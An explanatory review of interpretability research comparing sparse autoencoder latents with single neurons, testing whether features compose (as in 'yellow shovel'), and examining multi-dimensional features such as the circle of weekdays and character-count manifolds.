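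The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on the random numbers it starts training from, which are set by a "seed". *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) cites two studies of this. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only a fraction of latents recur after retraining with another seed, and Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the reproducible ones are concentrated in a fairly small group that matters for the model's function. A latent that doesn't recur may still match a real concept. If there is room for only one more San Francisco latent, one run might use it for Alcatraz and another for the Presidio. In that case, a single run is a poor guide to which concepts the model has.

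### Latents against simple probes

Peng and colleagues review two large tests of whether latents make concepts easier to detect, both with disappointing results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the latents of Gemma-2-9B did no better than classifiers that used its activations directly, even when data were scarce or the labels contained errors. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and found that four simpler methods detected them better than latents did. Prompting and finetuning also worked better than latents for making the model mention a given concept.

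Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to the reconstruction containing less information than the original activations. They argue that latents are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for, such as the topics that make people click on a headline. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't require latents to be the model's own units, because a list of directions can suggest good hypotheses even if training with another seed would have produced a different list.

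### The argument over single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons had seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Templeton and colleagues likewise found Claude's neurons much harder to interpret than the autoencoders' latents. The latents also didn't simply duplicate single neurons. For 82% of the latents sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

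In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata helped find the original example of superposition, but now thinks it was ordinary generalisation. Neurons appear to have unrelated jobs partly because they extend what they respond to step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

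A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the few neurons that are strongly active on each token. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The study still found some polysemantic neurons.

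Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Its inputs mix religion with computer security, but it promotes the same word in both contexts. Because that word is only a name, it would be a mistake to call the neuron a concept of either John.

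Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. They count the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. The dispute is therefore partly about which sets should count as concepts, but the methods also lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers switch neurons off.

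Neurons do fairly well on such practical measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from latents. In Shone and Dunlap's post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did.

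Scale may be a problem for this approach. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear label, an explanation of one prediction may be too long to follow.

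The two sides may also be describing different parts of the network. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, which is the vector that the layers pass along and update. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, whose individual entries have no special meaning. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If so, neurons could be individually interpretable even with superposition in the residual stream. Neurons also have an advantage over latents as candidates for the model's own units, because they don't change with an autoencoder's size or random seed.

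### Whether features amount to conceptual understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features give language models a basic form of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how it is connected. On their account, a model has conceptual understanding when it connects many different manifestations of a thing through a single internal representation. Their main example is the bridge latent, which responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures.

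Like Freiesleben, they also require the representation to play a causal role, and they take the steering experiment to show that it does. They explain how a model could misapply a concept by appealing to the functions that training gives its internal states, much as philosophers appeal to evolution to explain why a frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake.

The bridge latent supports much of this account, but the claim that there is a *single* representation is open to doubt. If a "tennis" latent is inactive for tennis rackets, it doesn't connect the different manifestations of tennis as it is supposed to. The fault may lie with the autoencoder rather than the model, but then finding a single latent is also weaker evidence that the model has a single representation.

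Images provide a more direct test. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate autoencoders on image and text vectors from four models that place pictures and captions in a shared space. They then paired latents that tended to be active for matching pictures and captions. In one model, the two latents for baseball had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, and the two for policemen 0.50. They also show that an autoencoder with enough latents will tend to give such a concept one latent for pictures and another for text. The result shows that a model can connect pictures with words without using the same direction for both, but it doesn't overturn the finding about the bridge, because these models differ from Claude.

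The steering experiment is also weak evidence that the model can misapply a concept. Claude called itself a bridge because researchers had forced the latent to an extreme value. Stronger evidence would be a case where the latent activated strongly for the wrong bridge during normal use and made the model answer wrongly.

Beckmann and Queloz treat connecting features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, as a separate and higher kind of understanding, so they don't require combination for conceptual understanding. Evans's generality constraint rules out this separation, since having a concept of the bridge would already require being able to combine it with other concepts. The bridge latent is active in many different sentences, as one would expect of a reusable part, but its activation alone doesn't show what the model represents about the bridge in each of them.

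## Whether the features for a shovel survive in a yellow shovel

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If latents are concepts in the interpretability sense, and a model represents a phrase by activating the concepts that apply, then the latents for "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", along with the latents for "yellow". Nikolai Bolik, Lennart Stöpler and Artur Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (August 2026). They call the set of latents active for an input its signature. If the prediction holds, the signature of "yellow shovel" should be roughly the union of the signatures of "yellow" and "shovel".

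### A toy model where the union holds

They began with artificial activations, to check that a sparse autoencoder can pass such a test at all. They took up to 100 nearly orthogonal feature directions in a 50-dimensional space and made each activation by adding the directions of the features present. They trained autoencoders on these activations, then presented pairs of features separately and together.

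Suppose one feature activates latents 1 and 2, another activates latents 3 and 4, and the two together activate latents 1, 3, 4 and 5. The expected latents are the union of the first two sets, {1, 2, 3, 4}. Recall, the share of expected latents that activate, is 3/4. Precision, the share of activated latents that were expected, is also 3/4. Jaccard similarity divides the number of latents in both sets by the number in either, which gives 3/5. In the toy model, all three scores were typically between 0.8 and 1. In a larger version with up to 5,000 features, the scores were poor when the autoencoder had far fewer latents than there were features, and rose sharply once the two numbers were comparable.

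The toy activations are built as sums, so this result shows only that a wide enough autoencoder can recover a union if the network stores one. An autoencoder for a real model may still be too narrow, because nobody knows how many features the model has.

### Adding adjectives to nouns

To test real models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 chains of phrases. Each chain starts with a noun and adds as many as five adjectives, mostly for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded the signature only at the noun. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "shovel" can reflect the adjectives before it. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five sizes of Gemma 3.

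If $F_0$ is the noun's signature by itself and $F_k$ its signature after $k$ adjectives, the lost-latent rate is

$$R = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|},$$

the share of the original latents that are no longer active. Suppose "shovel" activates 50 latents, and "yellow shovel" activates 35 of these and 20 others. The rate is then 15/50, or 30%, and the 20 new latents don't affect it.

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%, whereas it would be close to 0 if signatures combined by union. It rose by roughly 20 percentage points as the chains grew to five adjectives, and it was higher in deeper layers, where a single adjective removed about half the latents. The first adjective usually removed the most latents. Some loss is unavoidable in GPT-2, because its autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active and a new one can only displace an old one. Gemma's autoencoders have no such limit,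 but they lost latents too.

The rate doesn't distinguish latents by what they track. For example, a latent for nouns directly after an article should be active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" and switch off when an adjective comes between the two words. Such losses have nothing to do with shovels, and they could help explain why the first adjective matters most.

### Where the lost latents went

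A latent that is inactive at one layer may have been active at an earlier layer, where it was more useful. To check, Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's autoencoder to the activations of all earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early and late layers. In Llama, it was about 40% throughout. If an autoencoder trained on one layer is reliable on others, the models had often computed the information before it disappeared from the signature.

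A missing latent may have faded or been suppressed. Its value before the encoder replaces low values with 0 helps distinguish the two. This value is near zero if the latent has faded, meaning the activation vector hardly extends along the latent's encoder direction, and strongly negative if the vector points away from that direction, which suggests suppression. In the smallest Gemma model, around 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun. In Mistral, almost all were negative. In Gemma, at least, adding "yellow" mostly seems to weaken these latents rather than suppress them.

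One possible cause is interference between directions that aren't quite orthogonal. Suppose a shovel latent has the direction (1, 0), a yellow latent has (−0.2, 0.98), and a latent counts as active above 0.5. A shovel of strength 1 gives the shovel latent a reading of 1. Adding yellow with strength 3 lowers that reading to $1 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, so the shovel latent no longer counts as active, even though the network hasn't removed the shovel's contribution.

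Bolik and colleagues simulated interference by adding up to 2,000 randomly chosen latent directions to a noun's activation vector. In Gemma, this produced losses about as large as the real ones in some layers, but mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real losses grew with depth. The other models were much more sensitive to random additions than Gemma, yet their real losses were similar to Gemma's. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute but can't explain the whole pattern. The simulation only crudely approximates the effect of an adjective, since "yellow" presumably adds a few particular directions rather than hundreds of random ones.

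Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, doesn't explain the losses well either. Gemma's autoencoders were trained with a method intended to reduce absorption, but their losses followed much the same pattern as the others'. This comparison is imperfect because the other autoencoders belong to other models. But few autoencoders are likely to have a latent specifically for yellow shovels, so often no latent could take over from the shovel latents.

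### Signatures and typical birds

Bolik and colleagues also repeated Shani and colleagues' tests of human categories, but replaced the cosine similarity of activation vectors with the Jaccard similarity of two words' signatures. By this measure, "robin" is close to "bird" if the two words activate many of the same latents. One might expect sets of latents to match human judgments better than raw activations do, because people can often interpret single latents.

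The change either made little difference to how well the category boundaries matched human ones or made the match worse. In Llama, the highest adjusted mutual information with the human categories fell from 0.43 to 0.30. In the largest Gemma model, it rose from 0.40 to 0.44 with the best of six autoencoders. For typicality, the correlations with human rankings were scattered around zero in most categories. The signatures matched the model's own similarity rankings much more closely, so the autoencoder seems to have preserved the model's arrangement of birds without bringing it closer to the human one.

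### Poor latents or a poor theory of meaning

The losses may show that latents are a poor account of what the model represents, because latents also turn off when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent in GPT-2 stayed active when they paraphrased a text. Common latents stayed active at least 95% of the time, but rare ones did so only 65% of the time in a small autoencoder and 58.5% in a larger one that also allowed more active latents. Latents barely above the activation cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest above it less than 1% of the time. These autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active, so the figures may not carry over to Gemma. But Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a similar problem across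 seven types of autoencoder. Many latents with a clear interpretation failed to respond to new texts that resembled the ones that had activated them, and average sensitivity fell as the autoencoders got wider. We can't tell how much of the loss is due to the adjective without a comparable figure for paraphrases of "This is a shovel".

The lost latents may also be unimportant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the latents that failed to recur after retraining mostly tracked rare surface forms and had little effect individually. The lost-latent rate gives such a latent the same weight as a strong, stable one, so a model could lose 40% of its latents for "shovel" and keep most of what it represents about shovels.

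Some evidence also favours latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a sparse vocabulary tends to consist of reusable parts. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but they would then need both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone. Having the words "tree" and "sidewalk" would be simpler. If networks store reusable features like these, larger autoencoders should keep the common features that smaller ones find. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the latents in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger autoencoder tested, up to 131,000 latents. This makes it more plausible that many latents are real units of the model, but it doesn't show that they stay active when an adjective is added. A shovel latent could appear in every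 autoencoder and still be inactive for yellow shovels.

Phrases look more orderly in the vectors themselves. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, added the vectors of two words and compared the sum with the vector of the combination. For compounds such as "bookstore", the average cosine similarity was 0.77 across models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, against 0.87 for the best method they fitted to data. In the Google and Mistral models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was nearly as close to "red ball" as the vector of "red-colored ball" was. These models produce one vector for a whole text, so their vectors aren't directly comparable with Gemma's activations at a noun. Still, the result suggests that a network can combine colours and objects almost additively even if a list of active latents makes the combination look erratic.

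The other reading is that the meaning of a phrase isn't a union of properties. If it were, every adjective would be intersective, like "yellow", but "skilful" and "fake" aren't. A fake gun should lose some gun latents. *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) also raises the problem that adding the same vector for "good" to every noun can't change the standard to suit knives or pencils. Even ordinary combinations can lose typical properties, as when Hampton asked people about pets that are birds and "cuddly" disappeared, so a broken shovel might reasonably lose a latent for digging.

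This reading is weak for colours, because a yellow shovel has everything it needs to be a shovel. Bolik and colleagues' averages mix colours with sizes and conditions. Separate loss rates for "yellow", "small", "broken" and "fake", along with a rate for paraphrases, would do much to settle the question. If latents tracked meaning, "fake" should cause much larger losses than "yellow", and a paraphrase should cause hardly any.

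### Looking for concepts that add up

Some researchers have instead looked for directions that combine properly. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call a representation $R$ of concepts compositional if, for some positive weights,

$$R(c_i \cup c_j) = w_i R(c_i) + w_j R(c_j).$$

The vector for {red, sphere} should therefore be a weighted sum of the vectors for "red" and "sphere". Finding a good vector for each concept separately doesn't guarantee this. In the image model CLIP, a standard method found reasonable vectors for white birds and for small birds, but the pictures closest to their sum weren't of small white birds.

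To see what was missing, Stein and colleagues subtracted the overall average from CLIP's image vectors, then averaged the results for pictures of red things, pictures of spheres and so on. The colour vectors were roughly orthogonal to the shape vectors, but not to one another. The second result partly follows from the subtraction. If red, green and blue are equally common, their three vectors add up to zero, and three non-zero vectors that add up to zero can't all be at right angles.

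Their method, compositional concept extraction, builds this pattern in. It searches for a subspace in which the data form clear clusters, such as one cluster per colour, and uses the centres of the clusters as concepts. It then removes that subspace from the data and searches again, perhaps finding shapes. Everything found in a later round is orthogonal to everything found earlier. The table compares the method with the averages of labelled examples and with the best of the earlier methods on each test:

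| Test | Data | Labelled averages | Stein and colleagues | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding vectors (lower is better) | coloured shapes | 3.162 | 3.163 | 3.367 |
| | birds | 0.462 | 0.459 | 0.472 |
| | true and false statements | 3.743 | 3.689 | 3.708 |
| Predicting a combination from its parts (higher is better) | coloured shapes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| | birds | 0.808 | 0.648 | 0.663 |
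| | true and false statements | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.551 |

The method works almost perfectly on artificial pictures of single coloured shapes. It rebuilds the vectors for birds and statements slightly better than other methods do, but it is no better at predicting which examples show a combination such as "small and white".

One theoretical reason to expect additive structure is a proof in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026). It concerns linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of concepts, where each concept has two values. If these classifiers are to work on all the other combinations, and give the same answers whichever permitted combinations they were trained on, the vectors must be sums of one part per concept, with different concepts orthogonal. Several vision models partly had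 this structure, and those that had more of it did better on unfamiliar combinations.

A supervised sparse autoencoder fixes the concepts in advance. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) gave each concept on a list, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", its own block of ten numbers. The block is all zeros if a prompt lacks the concept and has the same learned values whenever a prompt contains it. They trained a decoder on about 1,500 prompts to turn the blocks into the vectors that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes from those prompts. Replacing the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including images with combinations of concepts absent from the training prompts. Other details of the picture sometimes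 changed too, and hair colour may be an easy case, as they acknowledge.

In this scheme, nothing can be lost when a concept is added, because every concept has its own block, so we can't use it to tell whether the image generator itself keeps concepts separate. The successful swaps are better evidence, since the generator had to turn each new sum into a sensible picture.

### Whether adding is composing

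Adding vectors satisfies the principle of compositionality as Montague stated it, because the operation $G$ that combines the meanings of the parts can be a sum. Addition also supports some systematicity, since a model that has vectors for blond hair and for riding a horse can combine them even if the two never appeared together in its training data.

But a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are arranged. Stein and colleagues note that their definition can't distinguish a "(small blue) car" from a "small (blue car)", where "small" might mean small for a blue car. They also exclude idioms like "hot dog", which is less of a problem. Uselis and colleagues concede that a list of concepts leaves out which attribute belongs to which object and how the objects are related. Additive composition is best seen as a special case of what philosophers mean by composition, suited to several independent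 properties of a single thing.

### Designing concepts into the model

In July 2026, Chen Shani argued in *From Found to Designed* that researchers should build concepts into language models instead of relying on those they find after training. The usual architecture doesn't require a model's features to be stable or to combine systematically, so it would be surprising if an autoencoder always found features with these properties. Shani sorts the ways of building concepts in by where the concepts come from (the model's own representations or human resources such as knowledge graphs) and by when they enter the model. Developers could train a model to predict a meaning shared by several wordings instead of one exact word, give it explicit units for concepts, or have it reason over concepts when it generates text. Changing the training objective is fairly easy but leaves the model opaque. Explicit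 units would be easier to inspect and edit but would require a more drastic change to the model.

Shani admits that explicit concepts need not combine by rules. A model could have one unit labelled YELLOW and another labelled SHOVEL, and still handle the combination by learned association. Representations with built-in rules of composition, like the tensors of Coecke and colleagues, remain largely untried in large language models. Researchers would also have to show that the model uses a designed unit for the concept on its label, a problem that probes and latents share. Someone has to decide whose concepts to build in, and fixing them too early could keep the model from learning some distinctions. No common benchmark exists for comparing the designs.

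The union test couldn't serve as that benchmark because a model with one permanent unit per word would pass it perfectly, even for "fake gun", where keeping every gun unit active is wrong.

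## Days of the week and concepts that need more than one direction

Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. A single direction can't represent this, because placing the days along a line in calendar order puts Monday at one end and Sunday at the other. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) showed that several language models arrange the days in a circle, which requires two dimensions. The day of the week is a concept in the interpretability sense, but it has seven possible values rather than being present or absent.

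### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two numbers can be plotted on a plane, so finding a plane doesn't show that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that either

1. vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of places might, or
2. are never active together, like separate directions for different breeds of dog.

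A feature is irreducible if it can't be split in either way. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round, which puts Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the first number is 0.62, the second can only be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two aren't independent. Both numbers are also non-zero for every day except Monday. Real activations fit such definitions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature came to splitting in either way.

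Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from using two latents for every point on a circle, so the autoencoder tends to learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle. They grouped latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups produced circles with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in the right order. They had picked these groups out by eye, but the groups also ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on their measures.

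### Days as sevenths of a turn

On a circle, adding $\beta$ days means rotating by $\beta$ sevenths of a turn. With $\theta = 2\pi\beta/7$, the rotation takes a point $(x, y)$ to

$$(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta).$$

Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97). For a rotation of three days, $\cos\theta$ is −0.90 and $\sin\theta$ is 0.43, so the new point is (0.20 + 0.42, −0.09 + 0.87), or (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. Saturday is five sevenths of a turn from Monday, and adding three sevenths makes eight sevenths, which is the same position as one seventh, so there is no need to subtract a week.

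Engels and colleagues tested three models on all 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but got only 8 right, about what guessing would give, so having the circle isn't enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

To find out whether the better models used the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to read a day's position on it. They then replaced that position with another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. At Mistral's eighth layer, the new day's answer led the original answer by an average of 2.58 in log-odds. When they used the plane the autoencoder had found instead, the lead was 2.01. When they placed the point elsewhere in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's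 angle.

### Adding in tens

These results show that the models read the day from the circle, but don't show that they rotate it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The model combines the month and the number at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues found no circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Even when the model had answered the question about months wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the copied activations produced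 the right sum 63% of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore came from converting the sum back to a month.

Llama represents the sum on circles with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 14 lies four tenths of the way round. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the computation of these sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

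This is good evidence of process compositionality, in which a system computes the whole from its parts. The model works out an intermediate result from "six" and "August", and researchers can move that result to another problem. But Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only questions about adding time.

### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

Researchers use the word "manifold" for a curve or surface on which the values of one variable lie. If the circle of days is a continuous manifold, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly on the Sunday side of Monday and "very late on Monday" slightly on the Tuesday side.

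Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Explicit clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving Wednesday's vector halfway to a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by about a minute at most. An equally large push outside the plane of the circle, along a direction from early to late, changed it by one to two hours.

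Sentences that left the day uncertain didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. When they steered around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Steering at a layer near the output gave smoother changes, which may explain why earlier work found the circle continuous.

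They acknowledge that days are unusually likely to look discrete, since there are only seven of them. A count has many more values.

### Counting characters

To continue text that has a fixed line width, a model has to predict where the lines break. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must work out how long the current line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running character count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much of the line is left.

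We can picture the twist by treating the count and the line width as points on a circle. Their inner product is largest when they are at the same angle. If we rotate the count forward by ten characters, the inner product is largest when the line is ten characters short of its full width, so a large value signals that the end of the line is near. The model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the line should break from those where it shouldn't. Interventions confirmed this account, and Gurnee and colleagues also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, much as visual illusions mislead people.

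### Order stored as size

A linear probe could read the positions of both days and character counts. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, described a case where a linear probe fails. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a single running state, to repeat up to nine symbols. The smallest networks gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and recorded its position in the size of its contribution.

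Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dog" is (0, 1), and the network adds the first word at full strength and the second at a tenth:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| cat, cat | (1.1, 0) |
| cat, dog | (1, 0.1) |
| dog, cat | (0.1, 1) |
| dog, dog | (0, 1.1) |

The network can recover the sequence by finding the largest contribution, subtracting it and repeating with what remains. But no direction shows whether the second word is "dog". The four states lie on a straight line in the table's order, and the second word alternates between "cat" and "dog" along that line, so no flat boundary can separate the two cases.

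In networks with 64 units, Csordás and colleagues could replace a chosen symbol correctly 87% of the time by adjusting the network's state at the right scale. Methods that looked for separate directions for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, succeeded at most 1% of the time. With 1,024 units, separate directions for each position worked perfectly. Small networks may therefore store order by size because they lack room for separate directions. This method suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order, and nobody has shown that large language models use it.

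This method does solve a problem with simple addition, since "cat, dog" and "dog, cat" no longer have the same sum.

### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

A sparse autoencoder could represent a circle of days with four latents pointing right, left, up and down. Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), would activate the left and down latents, for a total activation of 1.19. If Saturday had its own latent, one activation of 1 would be enough. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a separate latent for each day if the autoencoder has enough latents.

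Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say that an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild all of it. Otherwise the latents tile the manifold, each covering part of it. They call the manifold "shattered" if these parts barely overlap, and "diluted" if many latents overlap and no small group is enough to rebuild it.

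Five kinds of autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution. To rebuild manifolds for variables such as temperature, colour or year, they needed far more latents than the manifolds had dimensions. To represent years, most of the autoencoders learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade, so a year like 1987 would activate both kinds.

If tiling is common, the label on a single latent describes only part of a concept. Tiling could also explain why autoencoders often learn different latents when training starts from a different seed, since the same curve can be divided in many ways. Steering with one latent may work badly because it pushes the activation off the curve.

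To recover a whole manifold, researchers have to group its latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by comparing their directions, but latents for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups by looking at which latents tended to be active together or to exclude each other, though they compared the methods on only three manifolds with three latents each. With this approach, they also found an unexpected manifold for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

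Another option is to change the encoder. A standard encoder calculates every latent's activation at once, so related latents interfere. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is exactly (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that used only inner products would give the latents activations of 0.6 and 1, although only the second latent is needed. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a matching-pursuit autoencoder, which selects the latent that fits best, subtracts its contribution and then repeats the process on the remainder. In this example, it selects the second latent and stops because the remainder is zero.

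This design preserved the relations within and between levels of artificial concept hierarchies better than standard autoencoders did. It also found features shared by pictures and text in models that relate the two. The paper argues that a feature can be useful even if a single linear step cannot read it. The autoencoder still rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of directions, so this argument is about how features are read, not how they are stored.

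### Concepts that context moves

The vector for a word depends on the surrounding text, so giving each day a single place on the circle, as this section has done so far, is a simplification. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, presented in July 2026, therefore treats a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word occurs. The study covers 23 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. It measured how the vectors for about 1,000 words changed between a neutral prompt and five others, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving" followed by the word.

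Different words moved in different directions. In the four models reported in detail, the directions varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 with concreteness). Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The words still shared much of their movement. The study's reported variance implies that a word's shift was typically 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Adding one vector for a context is therefore a reasonable approximation, but it misses part of the effect.

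Similar words may move together more closely. When Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same web passages, the preceding text mostly shifted all seven by the same amount. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

The pattern of movement was also similar across models. The July study predicted how a word would move in Llama by averaging the movements of other words in Llama, giving most weight to the words that had moved like it in Qwen. These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights. A concept could therefore keep stable relations to other concepts even though its vector changes. But the prompts only drew attention to different aspects of a word, so the study doesn't show whether CAT stays stable when it combines with GREY.

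### What would refute the linear hypothesis

Whether these cases count against the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version. In a 2024 post, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguished a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, networks represent some or many features as directions, and in the strong version, they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith thought the evidence supported the weak version well and the strong one much less. A circle of days is compatible with the weak version, but it contradicts the strong one if every feature must have a single direction.

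Defenders can drop the requirement that each feature have only one dimension. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane, which two directions span. According to Csordás and colleagues, Chris Olah of Anthropic also argued that this requirement matters less than features being directions.

This defence can make the hypothesis trivial, because every collection of vectors has a set of directions that spans it. Similarly, almost any assignment of meanings is compositional if the grammatical rules can be chosen freely. The hypothesis needs further restrictions, for example that each concept takes up only a few directions and that separate concepts combine by addition. Bhalla and colleagues use a version like this, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds and a single direction is the simplest case. The days of the week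 fit this version. The small recurrent networks also add vectors, but no set of directions isolates what they store at each position, so they are a better counterexample than the days.

Smith also questioned whether a network needs an explicit representation of everything it can do. A chess program may choose a move because of a long search, without representing the reason anywhere. This is close to Dennett's point about the program that tends to get its queen out early. If much of what a language model does works this way, no list of directions or manifolds would fully describe it.

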